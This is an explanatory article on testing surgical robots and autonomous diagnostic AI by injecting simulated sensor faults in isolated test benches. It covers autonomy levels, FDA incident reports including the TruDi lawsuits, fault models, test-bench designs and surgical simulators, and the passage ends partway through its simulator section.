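# Simulated sensor failures as a safety test for surgical robots and autonomous diagnostic AI

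## Surgical robots, diagnostic AI and the case for testing faults before patients

Surgical robots and diagnostic AI systems rely on sensor data. When a camera image freezes, a joint sensor drifts or noise swamps a heart trace, the system may continue working with false information about the patient. Simulated sensor-failure testing shows how the system responds to such faults before it is used on patients. Engineers deliberately corrupt the system's sensor data, a practice called fault injection, in an environment isolated from patients, hospital systems, live data and outside networks. In place of a real patient, they use a virtual patient (a computer model of all or part of a body) or recorded scans and traces. They then check whether the system detects the problem, stops safely, or gives a wrong answer without warning.

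### How much the machine does by itself

Most surgical robots, including the best known, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, are teleoperated. The surgeon sits at a console, and instruments inside the patient follow the surgeon's hands. A smaller group of robots carry out a fixed plan. Think Surgical's TSolution One plans a knee or hip procedure around the patient's anatomy, and once the surgeon approves the plan, the robot mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. A few machines, nearly all in laboratories, choose their next action based on what they sense.

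*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission that describes autonomy by four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. With a teleoperated robot, the surgeon does everything except the physical execution. A plan-executing robot cuts by itself and often drafts the plan too, but a person still selects the plan and monitors its execution. If the machine also selects the plan, a wrong sensor reading can lead to a wrong decision without anyone reviewing it first.

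Researchers also grade autonomy in levels. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, screened 37,981 records from 2015 to 2023 and identified 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed onto the market. They placed 42 at Level 1, where the surgeon has continuous control, and four at Level 2, where the robot carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task. Three reached Level 3, where the robot generates a strategy for the individual patient, and none reached Level 4 or 5. Sources can grade similar behaviour differently. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One at Level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts autonomous bone milling at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery.

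That count stops in December 2023, but cleared products do not seem to have advanced much after that, since *Surgery 4.0* still describes most robotic surgery as tele-manipulation. Research has advanced further. In 2025, engineers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot trained by imitation had carried out the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, choosing each step from its camera images. However, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients, at least in its field. FDA is nevertheless preparing for it. The agency issued draft guidance on surgical robots in September 2026, as Kelly (2026) reported in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, and its *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026)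 announced a workshop for 2 and 3 December on robots with autonomous or remote operation.

Most diagnostic AI tools advise a clinician. The software marks a suspicious spot on a scan or labels a structure, and the clinician decides what it means. A few tools issue a result on their own. The standard example is IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, which FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. A clinic without an eye specialist can take the photographs and act on the result without a clinician interpreting the images first. The range of autonomy is likely to widen. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, an FDA discussion paper of August 2026 considers grading generative-AI devices partly by autonomy, from software that produces a health risk score to software that prescribes medication.

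### Sensors, controllers and the feedback loop

In a feedback loop, a sensor measures something, such as the angle of a robot's joint or the light reaching a camera. A controller, usually software, compares the measurement with a goal and computes a command. An actuator, typically a motor, carries it out. The movement changes what the sensor measures next, and the new measurement goes back to the controller.

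Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, traced the control loop of the RAVEN II, an open-source surgical robot for research. The surgeon's console sends a desired position and orientation for each arm over a network. The control software turns these into motor commands, and encoders, which measure how far each motor has turned, send readings back. The software uses the readings to update what the paper calls its process model, an internal estimate of where the arms are and what state the machine is in. The controller works only from this estimate, so an error in it can send the instrument to the wrong place even when the controller's calculations are correct.

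Engineers therefore distinguish between the terms fault, error and failure, which people often use interchangeably. A fault is the original defect, here a sensor output that differs from what the sensor should report. An error is the wrong value that the fault produces inside the system. A failure is wrong behavior that reaches the user or patient. If an encoder reports an angle two degrees off, the wrong reading is the fault, the wrong arm position the software calculates is the error, and the instrument pressing into tissue the surgeon meant to avoid is the failure. Many faults never cause a failure, because a second sensor contradicts the first or the robot is standing still. In diagnosis, a smear on a retinal camera's lens is the fault, the corrupted patch in the image is the error, and a mistaken report of healthy eyes is the failure. A silent failure is a wrong action or diagnosis given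 with no warning that the input was faulty.

Sensors can stick, drift, drop out, blur or fail in other ways, and each fault needs its own model in a test. Incident records are the place to check whether such faults hurt people outside a laboratory.

### What the incident reports contain

The largest count of reported problems with surgical robots is still *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016). It used language-processing software to extract every relevant report from 2000 to 2013 in MAUDE, FDA's public database of suspected device problems. The search found 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. US surgeons performed more than 1.7 million robotic procedures in that period, or about six reports per thousand procedures. A 2026 legal review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still treats these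 data as the most comprehensive available.

Sensor faults are not a category of their own in these figures, but some of the categories come close:

| Type of event, 2000–2013 | Reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | Movements without the surgeon's command, instruments the system did not recognise; 52 injuries and 2 deaths |
| System errors | 536 | The robot's own safety checks raised an error code; 61.6% of cases ended in a switch to non-robotic surgery |
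| Video and imaging problems | 275 | Lost or blurred picture; 52.7% ended in a switch to non-robotic surgery |

"System error" here means an alarm code, not the hidden wrong value described above. The last two rows mostly cover cases in which the machine detected a problem and stopped, or the surgeon could see that the image was lost. These failures delay surgery and sometimes lead to a change of operation, which carries its own risks. The first row is more worrying, though it combines uncontrolled motion with instruments that would not work.

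It is unclear how many of the deaths had anything to do with the robot. Alemzadeh and colleagues read 86 death reports by hand. The reporters had attributed half of the deaths to the inherent risks of surgery, and 27 reports gave no usable cause. Device malfunctions featured in 254 of the 410 injury reports they read. But under-reporting makes malfunctions look rarer than they are. Individual hospitals had published malfunction rates averaging 3% of procedures, about six times the rate in the database.

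Newer reports on orthopaedic robots show more silent failures. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) reviews 140 reports on joint-replacement systems filed between 2012 and 2025. Of the 46 reports on Zimmer Biomet's ROSA Recon robot, 27 concerned bone cuts that differed from the plan. In one, the surgeon planned to remove 9.5 mm but measured 13 mm, although the system's check during the operation had confirmed the cut. Of the 15 reports on an older navigation system from the same company, 8 concerned a display that disagreed with the surgical result, and the system showed no error message in any of the 8. Another 11 reports, on Smith & Nephew's NAVIO and Cori systems, concerned a software warning that should have appeared but did not.

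Those 11 reports also show how hard it is to count failures. They all describe one software problem, but they are filed under four different failure codes, and seven arrived on a single day. Rowe and Rowe did not calculate failure rates because they had no reliable figures for how often surgeons used each platform. A wrong cut may come from a tracking sensor, a poor match between scan and bone, or the saw, and it is seldom clear from the reports which was the cause.

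### The TruDi reports

Wrong position information came to wide attention through a case involving TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The surgeon holds the instrument by hand, without a robot, and a screen shows where its tip lies relative to the skull base and the arteries that feed the brain. In 2021 TruDi's seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine-learning software that identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points the surgeon picks.

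Reuters investigated TruDi in February 2026 (full text in Tuoi Tre News, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 2026). During the device's roughly three years on the market before the change, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, with at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Cerebrospinal fluid leaked from one patient, a surgeon punctured another's skull base, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

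Both stroke patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, sued in Texas. Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before building it in. Acclarent denies the claims in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that "no credible evidence" connects the system or its AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the allegations. On 21 September 2026 a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition over redacted parts of documents in one lawsuit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*. The decision concerned access to evidence and did not settle what caused the injuries.

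The rise from 8 reports in three years to 100 or more in about four may prove damning, but the comparison doesn't account for how often TruDi was used. If surgeons used it far more after 2021, reports would have risen even with no change in the software. The FDA cautions that reports often lack detail, that several can concern a single incident, and that they are not enough on their own to assign blame. Even if a position error were confirmed, it would still be unclear whether the fault lay in the AI functions, the instrument tracking, or the way staff set up and used the system, a question Asharq Al-Awsat raises. The distinction matters for preventing further injuries, because a conventional tracking fault would have nothing to do with machine learning.

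Reports on diagnostic devices give even less information. Tuoi Tre News cites at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on products from the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of these mention software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 alleged that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16, concluded that its device had missed one event, and attributed some of the others to how data was displayed. These counts don't distinguish faulty algorithms from sound ones that received a bad signal.

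### Why trials on patients leave the gap open

Many devices never go through a clinical trial, so trials cannot be relied on to settle such matters before a device goes on sale. Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots they studied, although all three Level 3 robots had it. The FDA does not require tests on patients for most AI-enabled devices.

A trial would also be a poor tool for this purpose. If a problem occurs with probability *p* in each operation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* operations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Unintended instrument operation was reported 1,078 times, or about once in 1,600 procedures. At that rate, a trial with 300 patients would have roughly a 17% chance of recording at least one case, and it would need about 4,850 patients for a 95% chance. If true rates are six times the reported ones, about 800 patients would be enough.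 For a 95% chance of recording a case that injured or killed someone, a trial would need close to 97,000 patients at the reported rate.

Seeing a fault once would not be enough either. A frozen camera image is harmless while the instrument is parked but dangerous while it is cutting beside an artery, so engineers need to know how the system responds to the same fault at many different moments. In a trial, they see the fault only when it happens to occur, often with too little recorded data to reconstruct it.

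Engineers could get around the rarity of sensor faults by causing them deliberately, but doing that to patients is indefensible. Research ethics allows some risk to participants when the knowledge is worth it and researchers have kept the danger as low as they can. A patient gains nothing from having a surgical robot's sensors deliberately disabled and may suffer a damaged artery, and engineers can test the same fault first without a patient. Consent does not make this acceptable. Volunteers do sometimes agree to be infected for a vaccine study, but doctors choose infections they expect to be able to control, and nobody can promise to control a stroke. The same objection applies to diagnostic AI, where the harm is less visible because a fault leads to a missed disease and delayed treatment.

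Simulation removes both obstacles. Engineers can freeze the same camera at a thousand different points in an operation and repeat the run after every software change without hurting anyone. But these tests cover only a modelled patient and the faults that someone thought to specify, and regulators are still deciding how much weight to give the results. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reported that in November 2026 industry and patient groups asked FDA to address questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulation in its draft guidance on surgical robots. It remains an open question how far simulated faults can stand in for real ones that trials will not catch and doctors may not deliberately cause.

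## What counts as a sensor failure and how it is modelled

Before engineers can inject a fault, they have to state what the sensor should report and how the faulty signal differs from it. Let *x*(*t*) be the correct value at time *t* and *y*(*t*) the value the sensor delivers. No sensor is exact, so its specification allows a margin of error, ε. The sensor is faulty when

|*y*(*t*) − *x*(*t*)| > ε

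or when no value arrives.

The acceptable margin of error depends on what the sensor's reading is used for. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance for devices that adjust a treatment automatically, warns that a sensor accurate enough to use on its own may be too inaccurate to control a treatment. The correct value also has to be defined carefully. In the guidance's example of oxygen therapy for newborns, the device has to control the oxygen saturation of arterial blood, but a pulse oximeter only estimates it from light shone through the skin, so an oximeter that is working properly can still differ from the arterial value.

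### The main fault models

| Fault | Faulty signal | Medical example | What the tester sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | *y* = *x* + *b* | An encoder slips on its shaft and reports every angle 2° too high | Offset *b* |
| Drift | *y* = *x* + *r*(*t* − *t*₀) | A glucose sensor reads a little lower each day | Rate *r*, or a curve in place of the straight line |
| Scale error | *y* = *a*·*x* | A force sensor that has partly come unglued shows 70% of the load | Factor *a* |
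| Added noise | *y* = *x* + *n*(*t*) | An electric cutting tool swamps a heart trace | Strength and frequency range of *n* |
| Frozen value | *y* = *x*(*t*₀) | A video image stops updating | The moment of freezing, or a fixed value |
| Dropout | No value | A surgeon's arm blocks a tracking camera | Length of the gap and what the software receives in it |
| Delay | *y* = *x*(*t* − τ) | An oximeter averages several seconds of pulse and shows a fall late | Lag τ, steady or varying |
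| Saturation | *y* = *x*, cut off at limits *L* and *U* | A sensor rated to 10 newtons shows 10 when the instrument presses with 15 | *L* and *U* |

Each formula applies from a start time *t*₀ until the fault ends. Before and after, *y* = *x*.

Most such formulas come from outside medicine. Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, give versions of everything in the table except delay and saturation. They also note that engineers have no agreed names for sensor faults. For example, their "noise" formula replaces the signal entirely, while *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) adds noise to the signal, so a test record that lists "noise" without a formula could mean either.

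The term "dropout" can also mislead, because studies model it differently. *Fault Matters* (2019) represents lost data as a null, an explicit mark that there is no value, while Balaban and colleagues set the output to zero. The difference matters for a robot joint, because zero degrees is a valid angle and the software may act on it. Some software also fills gaps with the last good reading, which turns a dropout into a frozen value.

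The size of the error can depend on what the patient or robot is doing. A 2° bias in a joint sensor is constant, and it puts the tip of an arm that extends 200 mm beyond the joint off by about 7 mm. A delay causes an error of roughly speed times lag. With a lag of 0.1 seconds, an instrument moving at 50 mm per second is about 5 mm from its reported position, but the delay causes no error when the instrument is still. A frozen reading starts out correct and becomes less accurate as the arm moves away from that position.

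*Development of a General Momentum Exchange Devices Fault Model* (2019), a spacecraft paper, models every sensor fault as *y* = *x* + *f*(*t*). For a reading stuck at *a*, *f* = *a* − *x*, so the error depends on the true signal *x*. In a simulation where the robot reacts to what it senses, that error can't be recorded in advance, so the fault injector has to compute it during the run.

### Choosing the size and timing

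Testers also choose how often a fault recurs. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) distinguishes permanent, intermittent and transient faults. The usual example of an intermittent fault is a loose cable. Balaban and colleagues consider intermittent faults the hardest to diagnose because they come and go at random.

Realistic fault sizes are harder to find than formulas. Data sheets may help. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) cites one that limits the change in an electrochemical sensor's scale factor to 5% a year. That figure would be no use for a glucose sensor, which is also electrochemical but sits under the skin for a week or two while the body reacts to it.

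Where records of real faults are missing, testers can try a range of severities. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, applied eight faults to models that forecast air pollution, wind power, transformer readings and road traffic. They raised each fault from harmless to severe, with drift reaching 0.75 standard deviations of the normal signal and spikes reaching 7.5. Some models that did best on clean data got much worse under faults. They chose the upper limits to make datasets comparable, not from records of real failures, and they say that any particular installation still needs checking against its own recorded faults. This check matters even more for surgical robots, which the study did not include.

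Testing every combination of eight faults, five sizes, four durations and 100 start times takes 16,000 runs for one sensor. Simultaneous failures of two sensors would require additional runs.

### Sensors on the robot

Many joint encoders count marks as a shaft turns. If one misses a few marks, every later angle reading is off by the same amount until the robot returns to a reference position. If it stops counting, the reading stays constant while the motor keeps drawing current. In the Intuitive Surgical talk *Safety For Surgical Robotics*, Hourtash (2009) used the stopped encoder as his example of a fast fault, which happens within a single cycle of the control software and leaves a person no time to react.

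Force sensors often rely on strain gauges, thin foils whose electrical resistance changes as the metal beneath them bends. Balaban and colleagues trace bias and scale errors to gaps in the glue or cracks in the foil, and intermittent readings to loose wires. Uneven temperature also produces a bias. A gauge on an instrument shaft could therefore show a force when the cool instrument enters a warm abdomen, even if nothing is touching the tip.

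Endoscope faults are modelled as changes to the image. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Fog blurs the whole view when a cold lens enters the body, and usually clears as the lens warms. Blood on the lens replaces one patch of the image with dark red. A common model for smoke is *y* = *Tx* + (1 − *T*)*A*, where *x* is the clear image, *y* is the image with smoke, *T* is the fraction of light that gets through and *A* is the brightness of the smoke. At *T* = 0.3, the contrast between tissue and vessel falls to 30% of normal.

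Smoke appears when the surgeon burns tissue, so the camera image is worst while the instrument is doing something irreversible. Many fault simulations, including the one in *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring*, pick start times at random. Random timing would place too many smoke faults at moments when they could do little harm.

Stereo endoscopes have two cameras and calculate depth from the shift between their images: depth = focal length × camera spacing ÷ shift. With cameras 5 mm apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, tissue 100 mm away appears with a shift of 50 pixels. If one image lags while the endoscope moves and the shift is measured as 45 pixels, the calculated depth is 111 mm, and a robot reaching for the surface would go 11 mm too far. Each image may look fine on its own. If one camera fails completely, the software loses this depth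 measurement.

Optical trackers follow reflective markers on the instrument and the patient. An arm blocking the line of sight causes a dropout. Blood covering part of a marker can shift its apparent centre slightly, and a knock to the marker fixed to the patient's bone displaces everything the system displays. Electromagnetic trackers locate a small coil in a magnetic field, so they work inside the body without a line of sight, but nearby metal distorts the field. The resulting error changes smoothly from place to place and looks like ordinary movement.

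### Sensors on the patient

A continuous glucose sensor measures the fluid under the skin, which lags behind the blood by several minutes. If glucose is falling by 0.1 millimoles per litre every minute and the lag is ten minutes, the sensor shows a normal 4.5 when the true value is 3.5, which is low. Lying on the sensor during sleep can cause the opposite error, because pressure reduces the flow of fluid and the reading drops even though blood glucose has not.

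Pulse oximeters give noisy readings when the patient moves and weak or missing ones when the fingers are cold. They also tend to read too high in people with dark skin. The FDA notes that they can be less accurate at low saturations, where accuracy matters most for an automatic ventilator.

An ECG electrode that comes off produces either a burst of noise or a flat line, which is also what a stopped heart produces. Breathing makes the baseline wander, mains electricity adds a hum at 50 or 60 cycles per second, and a patient brushing their teeth can produce a trace that resembles a dangerous rhythm. If a nurse swaps the two arm electrodes, the trace is clean but one of its channels is upside down.

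Common problems with retinal cameras are poor focus, a small pupil that leaves the edges of the image dark, and eyelashes across the view. A smear on the lens is recognisable because it appears at the same spot in one patient after another. A cataract also blurs the image, although the camera is working properly. The diagnostic software receives a degraded input in every case, and tests on corrupted images treat cataract blur much like poor focus.

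### Problems that look like sensor faults

A heart rate reading of 35 may come from a bad electrode or from a sleeping cyclist. The cyclist's reading is correct (*y* = *x*), but the true value *x* is unusual. FDA's guidance lists variation between patients under patient-related hazards and signal artefacts under device-related ones. Testers should also separate them, by altering the virtual patient in one set of runs and the sensor in another. Both sets are needed because a check strict enough to reject every unusual reading will also reject correct readings from unusual patients. The definition compares *y* with *x*, rather than requiring a broken part, because a working sensor can still give a wrong reading. For example, an ordinary oximeter counts blood carrying carbon monoxide as if it carried oxygen, so it can show a normal saturation in someone who is suffocating from carbon monoxide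 poisoning.

A faulty actuator can look like a faulty sensor. If an insulin pump's tube kinks, glucose rises and the sensor correctly reports the rise. The controller has only the difference between the sensor reading and a model's prediction, and a sensor reading too high would produce the same difference. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), calls this difference a residual. To tell whether the pump or the sensor is at fault, someone has to prick a finger and measure the blood glucose directly.

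In a software error, the sensor delivers the right number but the control program misuses it. The boundary between sensor faults and software errors is partly a matter of convention. FDA's definition of a sensor includes the algorithms that turn a raw signal into a measurement, so a bug in an oximeter's averaging code is a sensor fault, while the same bug in the ventilator's code isn't. Testers should define this boundary before they start counting faults.

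In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues classify each fault by several criteria, including whether it is malicious. Deliberate tampering may produce exactly the same signal as an accident. For example, the same formula describes a frozen video feed whether a broken cable or an intruder caused it. But an attacker can choose the worst moment and falsify several sensors so that they agree, so passing a test with randomly timed faults provides very little evidence that a system can withstand an attack.

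### Three hard cases

In a delay fault, a sensor reading is correct when recorded but arrives too late. An endoscope image that is half a second old, for example, can be sharp and well lit but no longer match the scene, so no check of image quality can find the fault. Windmann and colleagues make the same point about sensor data in general, noting that a stuck or mistimed channel can still look plausible. Hourtash listed the checks a reading should go through before it drives a motor, including limits, intact transmission, and agreement with a second sensor and a mathematical model. The old image would pass the checks on limits and transmission. Comparing it with the joint encoders might expose the delay if the instrument is moving. A time stamp would also help, unless the delay occurs before stamping, because the old image would then get a new time.

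A surgical navigation system can show an instrument in the wrong place even when its tracker works correctly and is accurate to within half a millimetre. This happens when staff have matched the scan to the patient badly. The system does this matching, called registration, by calculating a rotation and a shift that convert tracker positions into positions on the scan. If the rotation is 2° off, a point 100 mm from the centre of rotation appears about 3.5 mm from its true place, and nearer points are off by less. The surgeon faces the same danger as with a faulty tracker, so testers should include bad registration. They have to simulate it by corrupting the conversion, because adding a constant bias to the tracker would give the same error everywhere.

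The third case is a sensor and its backup failing together. Hourtash's talk shows a robot joint measured by both an encoder and a potentiometer, a simpler device whose resistance changes with angle. If each fails in one operation in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million operations. But the two may share a power supply, a connector or a mounting. If 5% of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, they fail together once in 200,000 operations, 500 times as often. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, which reproduces terms from a car-safety standard, calls these dependent failures, meaning that the probability of both happening is not the product of their separate probabilities.

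Worse, the cross-check between the sensors can miss a fault that affects both. If a bent mounting adds the same offset *b* to both readings of *x*, their difference is (*x* + *b*) − (*x* + *b*) = 0, and the software detects no disagreement. Using sensors that work on different principles protects against some shared causes, but not against a bent mounting. A test that corrupts only one sensor will not reveal this problem.

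### Where lists of faults come from

The standard method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out what each failure would do to the system. Sini, Passarino and colleagues (2022) used a version of FMEA on a prototype Mars rover in *A Simulation-Based Approach to Aid Development of Software-Based Hardware Failure Detection*. They scored each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how easily the system detects it. FMEA is thorough about broken parts, but it handles one failure at a time, and two teams may well score the same failure differently. Sini and colleagues counted 1,024 possible combinations of failed parts for a single steered wheel and had to sort them into 13 groups to make the analysis manageable. FMEA also tends to miss the badly registered tracker, because no part has failed.

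Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from an accident and works back to its possible causes. Analysts first list the ways a command could become dangerous: it might never be issued, be issued in the wrong state or at the wrong time, last too long or too briefly, or be issued but have no effect. Then they trace each possibility back through the control loop. For a sudden jump of a RAVEN II arm, Alemzadeh and colleagues identified causes such as a wrong joint position in the software's internal estimate and faulty USB communication, and they used causes like these to choose which faults to inject into the robot. STPA can catch failures in which every component works as designed but the combination is unsafe. However, the analysts draw the control loop themselves, so they will miss failures that involve anything they leave out. STPA also doesn't specify the size of an error, so "wrong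 joint position" could mean half a degree or forty.

Incident reports show what has gone wrong. Alemzadeh and colleagues read almost 1,500 accident reports when they defined their hazards. But as with TruDi, the reports rarely make clear whether a sensor was at fault. They also leave out silent failures that nobody connected to the device, and a new robot has no past reports to search.

Bench measurements show how noisy a sensor is, how fast it drifts and how long it takes to respond. They are less useful for measuring the effects of blood, smoke, hurried staff and years of wear. They also depend on getting a sensor to fail. Balaban and colleagues found few recorded sensor faults and had trouble producing particular ones on demand, so they added simulated faults to readings from a real motor-driven actuator.

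A sensible list draws on all four, but it will still be a weak guide to how often each failure occurs. Sini and colleagues could use simulation to judge how severe a failure was and whether the rover's software caught it, but they had to score its frequency from statistics on real parts. Similarly, simulating a thousand camera freezes in a surgical robot can show how often a freeze leads to injury, but not how often the camera will freeze.

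## The isolated test environment

Engineers inject sensor faults on a test bench with seven parts. The software under test is the robot's control program or the diagnostic model. A simulated robot turns the program's commands into movement, and a virtual patient or surgical scene responds to that movement. Sensor models calculate the reading each sensor would give, and the fault injector corrupts those readings. A recorder stores what happened in each run, and a component that software testers call an oracle checks whether the software behaved acceptably.

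### One time step through the bench

Suppose the control program is holding a joint at 30°, the instrument tip is 200 mm beyond the joint, and the tester has set a constant bias of 2°. One time step lasts a millisecond:

1. The sensor model reads the joint's true angle from the simulation and produces an encoder reading of 30°.
2. The fault injector changes the reading to 32°.
3. The control program compares 32° with its target of 30° and commands the motor to turn back.
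4. The simulated robot turns the joint by, say, 0.02°, to a true angle of 29.98°.
5. The tip shifts by 0.07 mm, and the virtual patient calculates whether it now presses on tissue.
6. The recorder stores the true angle, the reported angle, the command and any contact, and the judge checks them against its rules, usually after the run.

The next step starts at a true angle of 29.98°, which the program receives as 31.98°. The joint keeps turning until its true angle is 28° and its reported angle is 30°. By then the tip is 7 mm out of place, although the program's data show it on target.

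Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, define this loop mathematically for robots that handle everyday objects. With a sensor fault *F* added, it becomes

*s*ₜ₊₁ = δ(*s*ₜ, π(*F*(ψ(*s*ₜ))))

Here *s* is the true state of the robot and its surroundings, ψ is the sensors, π is the software and δ is the physics. The judge has to work from *s* because the software's readings have already passed through *F*. For diagnostic software that reads a stored scan, the calculation stops at π. This is a replay test, since the diagnosis doesn't change what the software receives next.

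### Confirming the fault and marking the run

An instruction to inject a fault does not guarantee that the fault occurred. Tian and colleagues check the recorded inputs, commands and states, and they discard a test as invalid if the records cannot confirm the change. They also check whether the robot ever met the dangerous situation, since a fault in handing over an object cannot matter if the run ends before the handover. Each run gets one of six results:

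- the bench itself broke down
- the records could not confirm the fault
- the dangerous situation never arose
- the task failed in an ordinary way
- the robot handled the danger safely
- the robot broke a safety rule

Of the 74 planned combinations of task, control software and fault, 63 produced valid results. Task completion and safety were recorded separately. In 82 valid runs, the robot finished its task but broke a safety rule, so a judge that checked only task completion would have passed all of them.

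The rules for judging a test run need as much care as the simulated faults. In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot withdrawing a needle from an eye through a small entry channel. A run fails if the simulation crashes, if the needle tip enters the eye wall outside the channel, or if a straight line between two recorded tip positions crosses the wall. Without the last rule, the tip could pass unnoticed through the simulated wall, which is only 1.2 mm thick. For example, if the recorder stored 30 positions a second, a tip moving at 50 mm per second would travel 1.7 mm between them.

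A narrow rule can also make a fault look harmless. In *A Time-series Data Generation Tool for Risk Assessment of Robotic Applications*, Ma, Patel and colleagues (2025) injected bias and noise into the joint sensors of a simulated industrial arm working beside a person's hands. Their judge recorded a violation whenever the tool came within 0.2 m of a hand. Bias caused violations in both drilling and welding, while noise caused none, because the path planner typically couldn't plan a movement until the noise stopped. But the noisy runs had delays and skipped steps, such as a missing drill hole. A rule based only on distance would also pass a surgical robot that cut an artery without first clipping it.

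Jiang and colleagues' tests included no sensor faults, yet even a repaired version of the controller failed 3.4% of randomly chosen runs. Testers therefore need to repeat each run with a simulated fault from the same starting position, without the fault, before they blame the sensor for a failure.

### Three ways to build a bench

In an all-virtual test, such as the one in Ma and colleagues' study, every part of the bench is a program. These tests are cheap, and many can run at once, but they tend to hide timing faults because a simulated clock can be paused. If the control program takes 5 ms to do a calculation that a real robot needs within 1 ms, the simulation may pause until the calculation finishes.

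Software-in-the-loop testing runs the real control program with simulated hardware. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues did this with the RAVEN II surgical robot in *A Software Framework for Simulation of Safety Hazards in Robotic Surgical Systems* (2015). They replaced the robot's motors with simple mathematical models and could replay recorded hand movements in place of a surgeon. In preliminary experiments, they injected 5,500 faults into the simulation and 110 into the physical robot.

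A fault injector can cause a fault of its own. The RAVEN II's control loop has one millisecond to do its calculations and exchange data with the motor electronics. In tests, an injector that interrupted the running program to change a value used too much of that time, and the instruments vibrated and moved unintentionally. Researchers instead wrote encoder faults into the program before compiling it. This adds almost no delay, but the program under test then differs slightly from the one that will control the robot.

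Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real device hardware to a simulated patient or surroundings. Fresiello, Muthiah and colleagues (2022), in *Initial clinical validation of a hybrid in silico—in vitro cardiorespiratory simulator*, connected a real implantable heart pump to a computed patient. Two chambers of liquid represented the left ventricle and the aorta. Sensors measured the pressure in each chamber, and a computer model calculated how the rest of the body would respond, in steps of one millisecond. Motor-driven gear pumps then moved liquid in or out of the chambers to match. In such a setup, a voltage dip in the heart pump would change a real flow of liquid, even if nobody had modeled voltage dips.

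This kind of test covers only the hardware on the bench. *Implementation and Assessment of an Augmented Training Curriculum for Surgical Robotics* (2025) describes a surgeon's console that controls a virtual operation while the robot's real arms stay still. The console is part of the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), an open platform for research on da Vinci hardware. This setup could reveal a loose connector in the console but not in an arm.

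| Fault | All-virtual | Real software, simulated hardware | Hardware-in-the-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biased encoder misleads the controller | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| The control program misses a deadline | Hidden unless modelled | Shown if the program runs in real time on the robot's type of computer | Shown |
| A connector works loose or the voltage dips | Only the modelled effect on the signal | Only the modelled effect on the signal | Shown for parts on the bench |
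| Tissue bleeds and hides the view | Only as modelled | Only as modelled | Only as modelled |

Hardware tests also have to run in real time. At one minute each, the 16,000 runs that one sensor might need would take 11 days without a break. Some faults would also damage the robot. It makes sense to search widely in an all-virtual test and then repeat the worst cases on hardware.

### What current surgical simulators cover

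Simulators differ in which parts of an operation they represent well, so the best choice depends on the fault being tested. CRESSim-Neo (Ou, Naheen and colleagues, August 2026) simulates a dVRK arm with soft tissue, blood, suction, thread and heat from coagulation, and produces colour, depth and ultrasound images. Its physics engine shifts points directly until they satisfy rules such as a fixed distance between neighbours. This is fast but less accurate for rigid contacts and joints, which Ou and colleagues warn can affect grasping and joint control. CRESSim-Neo should therefore suit a test with blood on the lens better than one with a slipping joint encoder.

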